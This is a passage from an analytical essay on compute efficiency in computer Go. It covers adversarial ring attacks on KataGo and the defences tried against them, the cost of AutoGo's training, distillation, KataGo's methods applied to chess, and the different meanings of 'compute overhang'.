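More search gives KataGo only limited protection, because its network makes the same misjudgement in most of the positions it evaluates. The search detects the danger only when it reaches positions very close to the capture. At 4,096 playouts, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman in ordinary games, the adversary won 97% of its games. At 10 million playouts, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo made its decisive mistake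 about eight moves before the capture in those games, compared with six in games where it searched less, so the adversary had apparently learned to set its traps further ahead. When tested with a billion playouts on five positions from games it had lost, KataGo chose a losing move every time.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Humans can also learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the top KataGo program on the same server, without computer help. He won even after giving the program nine handicap stones.

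No single Elo number can describe the adversary's strength. Its 97% win rate implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, while its results against humans place it thousands of points below. The efficiency measure has the same problem. The adversary took 14% as much compute to train as KataGo, so if beating KataGo were the test of strength, it would count as a sevenfold efficiency gain. The first adversary took only 0.13%, which would count as an almost 800-fold gain over KataGo without search. These absurd factors show why a comparison at fixed strength needs a range of opponents.

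### Attempts at a defence

Since December 2022 Wu has started a small fraction of KataGo's training games from positions where a ring attack is under way. The fraction was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network searching just 32 playouts. But it failed against adversaries that had trained further on the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, collected the earlier results and attacked newer networks:

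| KataGo network | KataGo's playouts per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

(The 10% for the 2022 network replaces the earlier 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.)

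Another attack, which needs no ring, tricks KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board then stops it from recapturing. The adversary using this attack won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 playouts, but did much worse against longer searches.

A more thorough defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the result. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier adversary, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 playouts. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The 2022 network it started from won 66% of its games against the defended version at equal playouts, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

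Tseng and colleagues then tested whether convolutional layers caused this vulnerability. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. The team trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. It reached about the level of top professionals at 32,768 playouts, but an adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a hybrid of the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

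That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never play an opponent that builds rings on purpose. KataGo has continued to train since May 2024, and its latest major release supports transformers, but the 2024 results give little reason to expect a change of architecture alone to remove the weakness. It is an open question whether KataGo's 2026 networks would withstand a newly trained adversary.

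### What "superhuman" covers

Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called human robustness. A program meets it if an ordinary skilled human could never take over during a game and reliably get a much better result. KataGo fails because an amateur could step in, capture the group inside the ring and save the game. KataGo is superhuman in that it beats the best humans in normal play, but it still makes some mistakes that humans avoid.

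The efficiency figures measure average strength against ordinary opponents. Wu's ratings come from games against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other versions of KataGo, none of which is trained to build rings. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, and that result holds even if a specially trained adversary can beat KataGo. Average strength is also what matters most to someone who wants a strong sparring partner or a tool for analysing games. I think this is enough to defend the claim that KataGo reached ELF OpenGo's playing strength with about a fiftieth of the compute. It doesn't support the broader claim that KataGo acquired every capability of the older programs with less compute.

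There is no sign that KataGo saved compute by omitting something that made its predecessors more robust, which would undermine the broader claim. Human players have beaten both ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero with ring attacks. The adversary trained on KataGo won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo and 6.1% against Leela Zero without any practice against them. Another team, Timbers and colleagues, trained an adversary that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero searching 800 playouts per move.

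Longer training did not remove the weakness either. The 2022 version of KataGo had used at least 30 times as much compute as the 2019 version, and it still lost to the ring attack. Between the 2022 and May 2024 networks, KataGo's cumulative training roughly doubled, from about 21,700 to 41,500 GPU-days, while the total compute behind a successful adversary rose from about 2,200 to 3,700 GPU-days. The later adversary won less often, so the defence had some effect, but the attack still took far less compute than the program it defeated. Nobody has published an adversary trained specifically against ELF OpenGo, so there are no comparable figures to show whether KataGo's efficiency gain extends to worst-case play.

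## Being first and catching up: where the later savings came from

In spring 2026 Eric Jang trained a strong Go program, AutoGo, for about $3,000. His preliminary figure for the compute is 3,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of what KataGo used in 2019. Five things can make a later run cheaper than an earlier one: new algorithms, more careful use of known ones, faster or cheaper chips, an existing program to learn from, and cheaper engineering. Only the first two reduce the compute needed to learn Go from nothing. AutoGo's saving over KataGo came mostly from newer chips and from having KataGo to learn from.

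### AutoGo's result

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, gave Jang a grant of about $10,000. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he spent the first $4,000 on exploratory research and about $3,000 on the final run, and kept some of the rest for hosting the program. Published figures for AlphaGo Zero and KataGo cover only the main runs, so they leave out the cost of exploratory research.

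Jang reports in *AutoGo*, the page for the project's code, that his best network won 77% of 104 games against a KataGo network that was current in April 2026. AutoGo won 42 of 55 games with Black and 38 of 49 with White. A 77% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 210 Elo points, though with so few games the true lead could be anywhere from 140 to 300.

Jang trained AutoGo against KataGo models, so the result isn't tabula rasa. It also may not reflect general strength, because a program trained against one opponent should do better against it than against others. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also trained adversaries against KataGo, and one of them won 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to a novice. Nothing suggests that AutoGo is that lopsided. Jang's page also doesn't give the number of playouts each side had.

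Another reason for caution is the network's small size. Jang describes a network with ten residual blocks of 128 filters, the same size as the one KataGo used on its second day of training in 2019. The KataGo network it played had 40 larger blocks of a newer type and needed roughly 80 times as much arithmetic per evaluation. If the small network won at equal playouts, it must have learned something quite specific about KataGo. Games against programs it had never trained on would show how much of the 77% carries over to other opponents.

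Jang was still checking whether he could train from random play when he recorded the podcast. The code includes a training loop, dated 26 April 2026, that uses only self-play. AutoGo's website described the program in June as "trained from self-play" but reported no from-scratch result, and none seems to have appeared since. Until one does, KataGo's 12,000 GPU-hours remain the better figure for learning Go from scratch.

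### Faster and cheaper chips

KataGo trained on Nvidia's V100. Jang used newer workstation GPUs, the RTX 6000 Ada and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. Nvidia rates the V100 at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the Ada card at about 364 trillion and the Blackwell card at about 500 trillion. One V100 cost about $3 an hour on Amazon's cloud in 2019. If Jang's $3,000 and his 3,000 GPU-hours refer to the same run, he paid about $1 per GPU-hour.

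| | KataGo, 2019 | AutoGo, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 12,000 | 3,000 | 4 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $3 | $1 | 3 |
| Cost of the run | $36,000 | $3,000 | 12 |
| Equivalent in V100-hours, at rated speed | 12,000 | 9,000–12,000 | 1–1.4 |

AutoGo's run cost a twelfth as much as KataGo's and used about a quarter of the GPU-hours. At their rated speeds, though, the chips in each run could have done about the same total amount of arithmetic, so newer hardware can explain nearly all of the drop in GPU-hours.

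Rated speeds probably exaggerate the hardware's contribution, because small networks rarely use a large GPU fully. Jang estimates a smaller gain, with half as many desktop Blackwell cards doing the work of KataGo's V100s. If each new card is only twice as fast, AutoGo used the equivalent of 6,000 V100-hours, half of KataGo's total. Part of the price difference may also reflect where each GPU was rented, since $3 was a large cloud provider's list price.

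### Learning from an existing program

Each position in AlphaGo Zero's training took the equivalent of about 1,600 network evaluations, nearly all of them for search. A new network can instead be trained to copy the policy of a finished one. This takes one evaluation by the finished network and the equivalent of three more to train the new one, which is about 400 times less compute per position if the networks are the same size.

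The copied policy also gives the new network more information than a record of the move played, because it can show that a second move was nearly as good and a third much worse. Jang gives this as the reason that distillation, which trains one network to match another's output probabilities, needs so few examples.

Copying alone won't make the new network stronger than its teacher, so Jang also used best-response training, which keeps the opponent fixed and rewards the learner for beating it. This works badly for a weak program, because if it loses every game, it can't tell which moves were better. Jang therefore advises starting from games between strong players, then improving. His early experiments included training on KataGo's games.

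A strong opponent also helps train the value output. Search is of little use while the value estimates are wrong, and games that competent players finish help the network learn to judge endgames. Search then carries those judgements back to earlier positions. AlphaGo Zero had to reach this point starting from random play.

KataGo has also been a starting point for further training. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how Wu trained it for a week on a single Go problem that modern programs all failed to solve. He used the same 28 GPUs as before and started from the strongest network of his 2019 run. The week took about 4,700 GPU-hours, in addition to the 12,000 already used to bring KataGo to roughly the strength of ELF OpenGo.

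Experiments in chess give some idea of how close a copied network can come to the original's strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes how Bertil Braun trained a chess program on eight GPUs in 2026 and then taught smaller networks to imitate stronger ones. One student, 13 times smaller than its teacher, was 291 Elo points weaker with 64 playouts each. When Braun gave it as many playouts as it could complete in the teacher's time, the gap was still 166 points. Another student trailed its teacher by 176 points with 25 playouts each and by 258 with 250, so longer searches did not make up for the poorer copy. These students were much smaller than their teachers, and a full-sized copy should come closer.

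AutoGo's final run took 3,000 GPU-hours, but it relied on KataGo as a teacher. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training had used about a million GPU-hours by May 2024, so AutoGo's run is 0.3% of that. Someone who wants a strong program now can leave out KataGo's training because it is already done, but an estimate of the compute needed to produce superhuman Go from scratch should include it.

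### What still helped in 2026

Jang had hoped that faster GPUs would make most of KataGo's special techniques unnecessary. His findings partly support this, though he calls them a preliminary guess.

Architecture mattered little in his experiments. He tried hard to make transformers beat residual networks but failed, and at small budgets the residual networks gave better results. Varying the number of playouts during training also made little difference, and AutoGo didn't need some of KataGo's extra training targets. AutoGo alternates between playing games and training, instead of the usual arrangement of running both at the same time on different machines. This wastes some GPU time but makes faults much easier to find.

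These results don't show that KataGo's techniques are obsolete. AutoGo's opponent had already learned from the ownership and score targets, and Jang says these targets become unnecessary when a program starts from a strong position. A fair test would train a program from scratch on modern GPUs without them.

Training on small boards still helped. On a 9 × 9 board, even random games often end in positions that resemble those from real games, and Jang found that 50,000 random games were enough to learn a fairly good value output. The network can then move to the full board having already learned something about how games end. The small board occupies one corner of a 19 × 19 grid and a mask blocks out the rest, so the same weights work on either size.

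KataGo's documentation shows that it has used masking in all its runs, with one network learning every board size from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19. Jang instead suggests training on small boards first, then large ones. *Curriculum Learning in the game of Go* (Oppenhuis, 2025) proposes the same order as a way to reduce AlphaGo Zero's compute.

Jang suggests using small boards to shorten the stage in which AlphaGo Zero caught up with a network trained on human games. The possible saving depends on how long the full run is. Skipping that stage completely would save up to a third of the compute in the three-day run but only about 3% in the 40-day run. A head start therefore helps most when a project stops early, as low-budget projects usually do.

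### KataGo's methods in chess

Braun's chess program is a better test of KataGo's methods than AutoGo, because it started from random weights and learned by self-play. Training took two and a half days on eight GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours, and produced 3.25 million finished games. With 100,000 playouts per move, the program reached 3,251 Elo on a scale based on Stockfish 13, a leading chess program, running at fixed search limits.

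| KataGo's method | What happened in chess |
|---|---|
| Starting with a small network | Kept. Moving from small to medium worked repeatedly, but a larger network brought no clear gain |
| Global pooling | Kept. Learning seemed faster, with no clear difference in final strength |
| Forced playouts with pruning | Kept |
| Predicting the next turn's search | Kept, without a long separate test |
| Learning more often from surprising positions | Kept for 70% of training samples |
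| Playout cap randomization | Dropped |

KataGo adopted the fifth method, which trains more often on "surprising" positions, after its 2019 run. A position is surprising if the search changed the policy's probabilities a lot, which suggests that the network still has something to learn there. Braun favored surprising positions when drawing 70% of the samples and drew the other 30% evenly, because a search can also disagree with the policy by chance.

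Braun dropped playout cap randomization from his chess program. Chess games are shorter than games of Go, and his value output was already learning well without it. When he gave a quarter of the moves 600 playouts and the rest 150, the short searches used 43% of the playouts but supplied no main training examples. They also left the GPU underused, because once they finished, only about 128 of 512 games were still searching, and these filled 86 of the 320 places in each batch. The final version gives every move a full search and raises the limit from 300 to 800 playouts as training progresses.

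Some of the program's speed came from better software rather than from learning with fewer playouts. In Braun's tests, an optimised Nvidia tool ran the network 1.86 times as fast as the standard version. Switching to 8-bit whole numbers, which Google's first TPU had already used for AlphaGo, made it a further 1.31 times as fast. This required a redesigned network, because rounding an ordinary one to 8 bits made it choose a different top move in at least three-quarters of positions. In actual self-play, 8-bit arithmetic increased speed by 39% for the medium network and 14% for the small one.

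Other improvements worked well in isolation but did little to help training. One method learned to end searches early and skipped about 14% of the playouts, but new networks arrived only 3% sooner because training overlapped with self-play. Another method gave more playouts to difficult positions. Its choices matched those of long searches more closely, but the program trained with it ended up 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. Braun suspects that the searches of easy positions were so short that the network was mostly copying itself.

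Jang expects the same problem in AI research generally, with compute-saving techniques often overlapping so that their combined saving is smaller than the product of their separate savings. Wu's six ablations can't rule this out for KataGo, and Braun's failures show that it can happen in practice.

### Newer algorithms

OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that AlphaZero, a year after AlphaGo Zero, needed eight times less compute to reach the same level. This is hard to reconcile with the published runs. AlphaZero's 34-hour run used 5.6 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run but twice as much as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. In DeepMind's 2017 preprint, AlphaZero beat the three-day version by 60 games to 40. The two programs needed almost the same compute to pass AlphaGo Lee. The eightfold estimate therefore seems to depend on a comparison with the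 40-day run, and is weak evidence that AlphaZero's algorithm was more efficient.

A later DeepMind algorithm addresses a weakness in both programs. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) showed that AlphaZero's training can fail to improve the policy when the search doesn't try every move. With four playouts, for instance, visit shares can only be multiples of 25%, and a move that the search never tried gets a share of zero, even if it is the best one.

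Gumbel AlphaZero changes both how the search divides its playouts and what the policy learns from the search. It first draws a few different candidate moves at random, favoring moves to which the policy gives a higher probability. The random numbers used for this draw follow the Gumbel distribution, which gives the method its name. The search then divides its playouts into rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates between rounds. With 16 playouts and four candidates, each candidate gets two playouts, the worse two are dropped, and the remaining two get four more each.

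The policy then learns from the estimated values instead of the visit shares:

new policy(a) ∝ P(a) × exp(σ(Q(a)))

Here σ multiplies the value by a factor that grows with the length of the search. Moves that the search didn't try receive an estimated value, so they keep some probability. Suppose three moves have policy probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and average values of 0.10, 0.20 and −0.10. If the factor is 10, the new probabilities are 42%, 57% and 1%. The second move overtakes the first because its value is higher, no matter how few playouts produced that estimate. If the values are accurate, the new policy is never worse than the old one on average.

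On a 9 × 9 board, the method could learn from as few as two playouts per move. With long searches it performed about as well as the older algorithm, so the gain is largest when compute allows only short ones. That gain doesn't translate directly into less compute for a superhuman program on the full board, where accurate values may depend on longer searches.

In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) drop search from training. Their program, QZero, learns a value for every move directly and reuses positions from past games. It started from random play and trained for five months on modest hardware. Each game takes much less compute without search, but the program loses the correction that search supplies at every move, so the total compute needed for training may not fall.

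### KataGo after 2019

By May 2024, KataGo's total training compute had reached about 80 times that of its 2019 run. Its networks have also grown, and the 2026 network that AutoGo played against takes roughly ten times as much arithmetic per evaluation as the final 2019 network.

This increase is consistent with the efficiency gains, because Wu's 50-fold figure refers to the compute needed to reach ELF OpenGo's level, which KataGo passed long ago. KataGo's developers and the volunteers who now supply its games have used better methods and more hardware to make the program stronger, rather than to reach the old level with less compute. A chart of the compute used to train the best Go program would therefore not show the fall in the compute needed for a given strength.

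### Cheaper engineering

AlphaGo Zero's paper has 17 authors, while Jang had Anthropic's Claude models run most of his experiments. He gave them one set of instructions for improving a chosen measure, such as the speed of self-play, by changing the code and testing the result. He gave them another for carrying out a single experiment, plotting the data and writing a report. He completed more than 150 experiments this way in under seven weeks.

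The models Jang used in early 2026 were good at tuning settings and running experiments but poor at choosing what to try next. They tended to keep pursuing unproductive approaches, and he often had to notice that something was wrong before Claude could find the bug.

Cheaper labour doesn't reduce the compute a given run uses, but it can lead to a better run. Wu's corrections and improved settings roughly doubled KataGo's learning speed in 2019, and AI models can now do much of this work. A small project can still succeed without these models, as Wu showed by developing KataGo largely by himself before they existed.

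### How much was possible in 2017?

Jang argues that doing something first always takes much more compute than catching up. The first team is trying to get a system to work at all, so it has little reason to save compute, and it has no earlier program to learn from.

ELF OpenGo is an exception within Go to the pattern of latecomers needing less compute. Facebook knew that AlphaZero's method worked and had DeepMind's description of it, but its run used more compute than AlphaZero's 34-hour run and over three times as much as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Knowing that superhuman Go was possible was not enough to reduce the compute needed. KataGo, also a latecomer, saved compute because Wu found better methods.

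Nearly everything KataGo needed was available in 2017. Nvidia announced the V100 that May. Darkforest had already predicted the opponent's reply, and the original AlphaGo had been given information about liberties and ladders, similar to KataGo's Go-specific inputs. DeepMind removed those inputs from AlphaGo Zero to see what a program could learn from the stones alone.

Dividing ELF OpenGo's 9 × 10^22 FLOP by 50 gives a rough estimate of 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP for KataGo.

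| Target | AlphaGo Zero's compute | Saving with all of KataGo's methods | Saving without the Go-specific ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee's level | 1.3 × 10^22 | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| End of the three-day run | 2.7 × 10^22 | 15-fold | 6-fold |

The last column divides by 2.6, the combined factor for the Go-specific techniques in Wu's ablations. The first row is probably too low because KataGo ended up stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The second row rests on the assumption that KataGo matched the three-day AlphaGo Zero, which nobody has tested.

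So a program as general as DeepMind wanted could perhaps have needed three to six times less compute on 2017 hardware. Finding the methods would have been harder than using them. Wu could draw on two years of public experience with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and he still needed a second run to correct the first. Jang had a similar problem when he tried to measure how strength grows with compute before his search was working properly, because bad data made the measurements of little use. Improving efficiency usually requires a working system to experiment on, and in 2017 only DeepMind had one.

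Little of the further drop from KataGo to AutoGo was possible in 2017, because it depended on later chips and on KataGo. DeepMind already had two strong programs to train against, AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, although Jang says that the AlphaZero team had no existing policy to train against because they wanted AlphaZero to learn from scratch. Training against either program might have saved a lot of compute, but the result could not have shown that a program can master Go without human games.

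## What compute overhang means, and which kinds Go shows

KataGo matched ELF OpenGo's strength using 28 GPUs, while Facebook had used 2,000. Anyone who still had 2,000 GPUs in June 2019 had far more computing power than KataGo's method needed to reach that strength. Researchers call a surplus like this a compute overhang, or hardware overhang, and some worry that it could let AI capabilities increase suddenly. But they use the term for several different surpluses, and there are figures from Go for three of them.

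### Where the term comes from

An early use of the term "hardware overhang", and perhaps the first, is in Anders Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). The post summarised a talk he gave with Carl Shulman on how quickly AI might improve after reaching human level. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level system will take nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find them, they can immediately run many copies of the system, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg called this second situation a hardware overhang.

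*Hardware overhang* (2018), from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives a similar definition, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives. LessWrong's wiki page *Computing Overhang*, which dates from 2012 or earlier, instead describes new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman uses "overhang" to mean how quickly leading laboratories could improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by training with more compute.

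*Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that the author's friends gave several definitions when asked what the term meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The piece argues that this concept is not useful, because with good enough methods very little hardware would be enough. It recommends defining the term every time, or avoiding it.

All these meanings compare the compute someone has with the compute a method needs, so one can write an overhang as a ratio:

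overhang = compute available / compute needed

The number means little until one says whose compute it is and what they need it for.

| Kind of overhang | Compute available | Compute needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware waiting for a method | One year on Titan, the fastest supercomputer of late 2012 | Training AlphaGo Zero to AlphaGo Lee's level | about 60 |
| Gap between training and running | The 5,000 TPUs that played AlphaZero's training games | Four TPUs for one AlphaZero player | 1,250 |
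| Later efficiency | ELF OpenGo's 74 GPU-years | KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years | about 50 |

### Hardware waiting for a method

AlphaGo Zero's method could have run on hardware sold years before 2017. The GTX 680, a graphics card that Nvidia sold for about $500 in 2012, could do up to 3.1 trillion operations per second. The GTX 1080, from 2016, cost about $600 and could do up to 8.9 trillion. KataGo's V100s averaged about a third of their rated speed, and the table uses the same fraction for the older cards.

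| Target | FLOP | GTX 680s needed for one year | GTX 1080s needed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee's level, by AlphaGo Zero's method | 1.3 × 10^22 | 400 ($200,000) | 140 ($84,000) |
| AlphaGo Zero's full 40-day run | 3.2 × 10^23 | 9,800 ($4.9 million) | 3,400 ($2 million) |
| ELF OpenGo's level, by KataGo's methods | 1.8 × 10^21 | 55 ($28,000) | 19 ($12,000) |

The prices cover only the cards. Electricity and the computers housing them might have doubled or tripled the cost, and the software of 2012 would probably have used the cards less efficiently. Even so, a company could have afforded the first of these runs in 2012. Memory was no obstacle either, since the 20-block network's roughly 23 million weights take up less than 100 megabytes and a GTX 680 had two gigabytes.

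By 2016 Google's data centres had the hardware to train a Go program stronger than AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero took about 57,000 TPU-hours to surpass AlphaGo Lee. The hardware AlphaGo Lee used in its match could have generated the training games AlphaGo Zero needed to reach that point in seven weeks. At Google's later rental price, the TPU time would have cost about $370,000.

In 2012, however, the method was incomplete. AlphaGo Zero used policy iteration, which dates from 1960, and a kind of tree search that dates from 2006. But its network also relied on batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that makes deep networks easier to train, and on residual blocks, which became public at the end of that year. DeepMind submitted its paper on the complete method in April 2017, at least five years after the hardware was available but little more than a year after the last major component appeared.

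Such a surplus produces a jump in capability only if somebody uses it to go beyond the existing level. If DeepMind had stopped training after 36 hours, it would have had only an equivalent of AlphaGo Lee that needed less compute. The 40-day run used 25 times as much compute and produced a much stronger program. The method must also arrive nearly complete, or earlier versions will use up part of the surplus first. In Go, AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master each used some of the ideas before AlphaGo Zero combined them. Finally, extra compute must still make a program stronger at the level it has already reached, which is easy to test in chess.

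### Modern chess engines on old computers

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the LessWrong contributor hippke, estimates how well Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016, would have played on old computers. Hippke had the engine play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older engines, and limited the number of positions it could search to imitate slower hardware. He estimated that Stockfish 8 running on a home computer from 1994 would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov. In 1997, Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

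His follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used Stockfish speeds measured on real old computers, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. The chess programs of the time did not reach Kasparov's level on home computers until about 2006, so the overhang was still around ten years.

The same experiment shows how much strength each cut in compute takes away. Each row below has a sixteenth of the search of the row above:

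| Positions searched per move | Elo | Points lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

The same overhang can produce a large jump in strength or hardly any, depending on how much a program already searches. A 16-fold surplus of playing compute adds less than 100 points at the top of the table, but at the bottom it is the difference between a strong club player and a grandmaster.

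In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke reversed the test. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well in fast games. Good desktop processors had become only about eight times as fast in that time. Running the old engine on the newer hardware closed 30 to 50% of the rating gap between the engines, depending on which rating list he used. He also tried Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, against Stockfish 14, but Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he could not tell how much compute it would have needed to play equally well.

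These tests measure playing compute. A 1997 computer could have run Stockfish 8, but that doesn't mean anyone could have created it with the computers of the time. Stockfish's developers check their changes with thousands of games on modern computers, which a programmer in 1997 could not have done.

Neural networks are also limited by memory. AlphaGo Zero's network would not have fit in the memory of a typical home computer from 1994, so it could not have run there even slowly. Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess engine, did run on a 1990s Pentium, where it needed only about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo.

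Nobody has published the equivalent test for Go, but a rough calculation is possible. By the earlier estimate, AlphaGo Zero's 40-day network needs about 20 playouts, or 0.7 trillion operations, to choose a move at AlphaGo Lee's level. Intel's Core i7-920, a desktop processor from late 2008, could do up to 85 billion operations per second. At a third of that speed, it would take 25 seconds per move, which is fast enough for a professional game. If the network needs 100 playouts instead, each move would take two minutes, which is too slow. If 20 playouts are enough, the overhang in playing compute was more than seven years when AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, not far from the ten years in chess.

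### Many copies of a finished program

Training an AI system usually takes far more hardware than running it. AlphaZero used four TPUs to play a match, so when training ended, the 5,000 TPUs that had generated its training games could have run 1,250 copies at match strength at once.

The number of copies depends on how strong each has to be. In matches Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a minute per move, enough for four TPUs to evaluate about 960,000 positions, compared with 800 positions in 0.2 seconds during training. The 5,000 chips could choose about 25,000 moves per second at the training setting, but only about 21 at the match setting. If they ran AlphaGo Zero's 40-day network with 20 playouts per move, they could choose about 500,000 moves per second. At one move a minute, that would be enough for 30 million players of roughly AlphaGo Lee's strength. (With 100 playouts per move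 it would be six million.)

This overhang was very large in Go, but the extra copies did not make AlphaZero a stronger player. A game of Go is a single task, and 1,250 copies playing separate games are each only as strong as one. Combining all their hardware in one search would help somewhat. If each doubling of hardware added 47 Elo points, as it did for AlphaGo Fan between 8 and 176 GPUs, a 1,250-fold increase would add about 480 points, but playing one side of one game would then take all 5,000 chips.

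Copies need work they can divide to produce a jump. Software development and scientific research are plausible examples, since many people already work on different parts of the same project. devrandom (2024) estimated in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run on the order of a million copies at once. How much those copies could achieve would depend on how well they could share the work and whether some steps, such as slow experiments, have to happen one after another. Their owner also could not use the same hardware for the next training run while it was running the copies.

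AlphaZero had one task of this kind, its own training, and its chips were already running thousands of copies for self-play. The overhang was therefore partly in use from the start, and DeepMind could have kept using it by training for longer.

KataGo had a much smaller gap between the hardware used for training and the hardware needed to play. One V100 can run a strong player, so KataGo's training hardware could run about 28 copies. Wu's methods created a 50-fold overhang for anyone who still had Facebook's hardware, but someone who bought only what KataGo needed for training would have far fewer spare chips for running copies.

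### What a 50-fold saving buys

An efficiency gain can reduce the compute needed to match an old result, or it can produce a better result with the same compute. Wu used less compute when he matched ELF OpenGo on 28 GPUs. Others used even less. Wu reports that several people had used his code to go from random play to strong amateur level or better in days, on a single GPU. Getting a stronger program instead requires keeping the compute budget high, and the result depends on how fast strength grows with more training.

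The learning curves of AlphaGo Zero and KataGo give several estimates:

| Stage of training | Increase in total training compute | Elo gained | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, hour 36 to hour 72 | 2-fold | 760 | 760 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run to 40-day run | 12-fold | 690 | 190 |
| KataGo 2019, day 0.75 to day 1.75 | 6-fold | 426 | 170 |
| KataGo 2019, day 1.75 to day 7.5 | 13-fold | 521 | 140 |
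| KataGo 2019, day 7.5 to day 19 | 3.5-fold | 405 | 225 |
| KataGo 2020, day 13 to end of run | about 12-fold (by time) | over 700 | about 200 |

The last row comes from KataGo's project page. Wu's third major run lasted about five months between December 2019 and June 2020. It passed the 2019 program after 12 to 14 days and finished more than 700 points above it. The table assumes the hardware stayed roughly constant during the run.

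The 760 points in the first row are an outlier. DeepMind lowered the learning rate during the run, which often raises a network's strength quickly, and a program improves fastest while it still has basic mistakes to correct. The other rows show gains of 140 to 225 points per doubling, with no clear slowdown. Fifty times as much compute is 5.6 doublings, which at those rates would add about 800 to 1,300 points.

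That range is probably too high. KataGo's ratings come from games with equal playouts, and its later networks took more compute per playout. At equal time, the last step of the 2019 run would be worth about 220 points, not 405. The gaps may also be inflated because most of the games were between related programs. According to hippke's benchmark, Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3 in the developers' own tests but only 379 points stronger on a list that included many other engines. Applying both corrections to the last step leaves about 73 points per doubling, or about 410 points for a 50-fold increase. The second correction may be too large for KataGo, because Wu's test games included ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. A 410-point lead would still mean winning about 91% of games.

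AlphaZero used about twice as much training compute as the three-day AlphaGo Zero and beat it 60–40, a less encouraging gain of only 70 Elo points. The match was 100 games, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 150 points. The two programs also learned by slightly different methods, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of more training.

Using a 50-fold saving in compute to train for longer therefore makes a Go program much stronger. The gain per unit of compute shrinks, though, even if each doubling adds the same number of points, because each doubling takes as much compute as all the training before it. The first doubling of KataGo's 2019 run would have taken another 1.4 GPU-years, and the sixth about 45. Gains must stop at perfect play, as they did in Jones's experiments with Hex, but nobody knows how far today's Go programs are from it.

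In practice, the compute saving led to stronger play only slowly. KataGo's public run, which began in November 2020, has collected more than 92 million games from 1,376 contributors, according to KataGo's training site. The 2019 run had 4.2 million games. By May 2024, KataGo's total training had taken about 114 GPU-years, which Facebook's 2,000 GPUs could have supplied in three weeks.

This overhang could have produced a jump in 2019 only if an organisation with thousands of GPUs had adopted Wu's methods soon after he published them and cared enough about Go to use its full budget on it. The methods would also have had to stay efficient at that scale, where more games go out of date before they finish. No such run seems to have taken place, probably because Go was no longer an important goal for the companies that could afford one.

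### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs regularly cause jumps, other technologies should show such jumps too. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for cases in which a law, a war or some other outside cause had halted progress while an important input kept improving. His concern was that chips would improve during a temporary ban on AI development, and that laboratories might make several years' progress at once when it ended.

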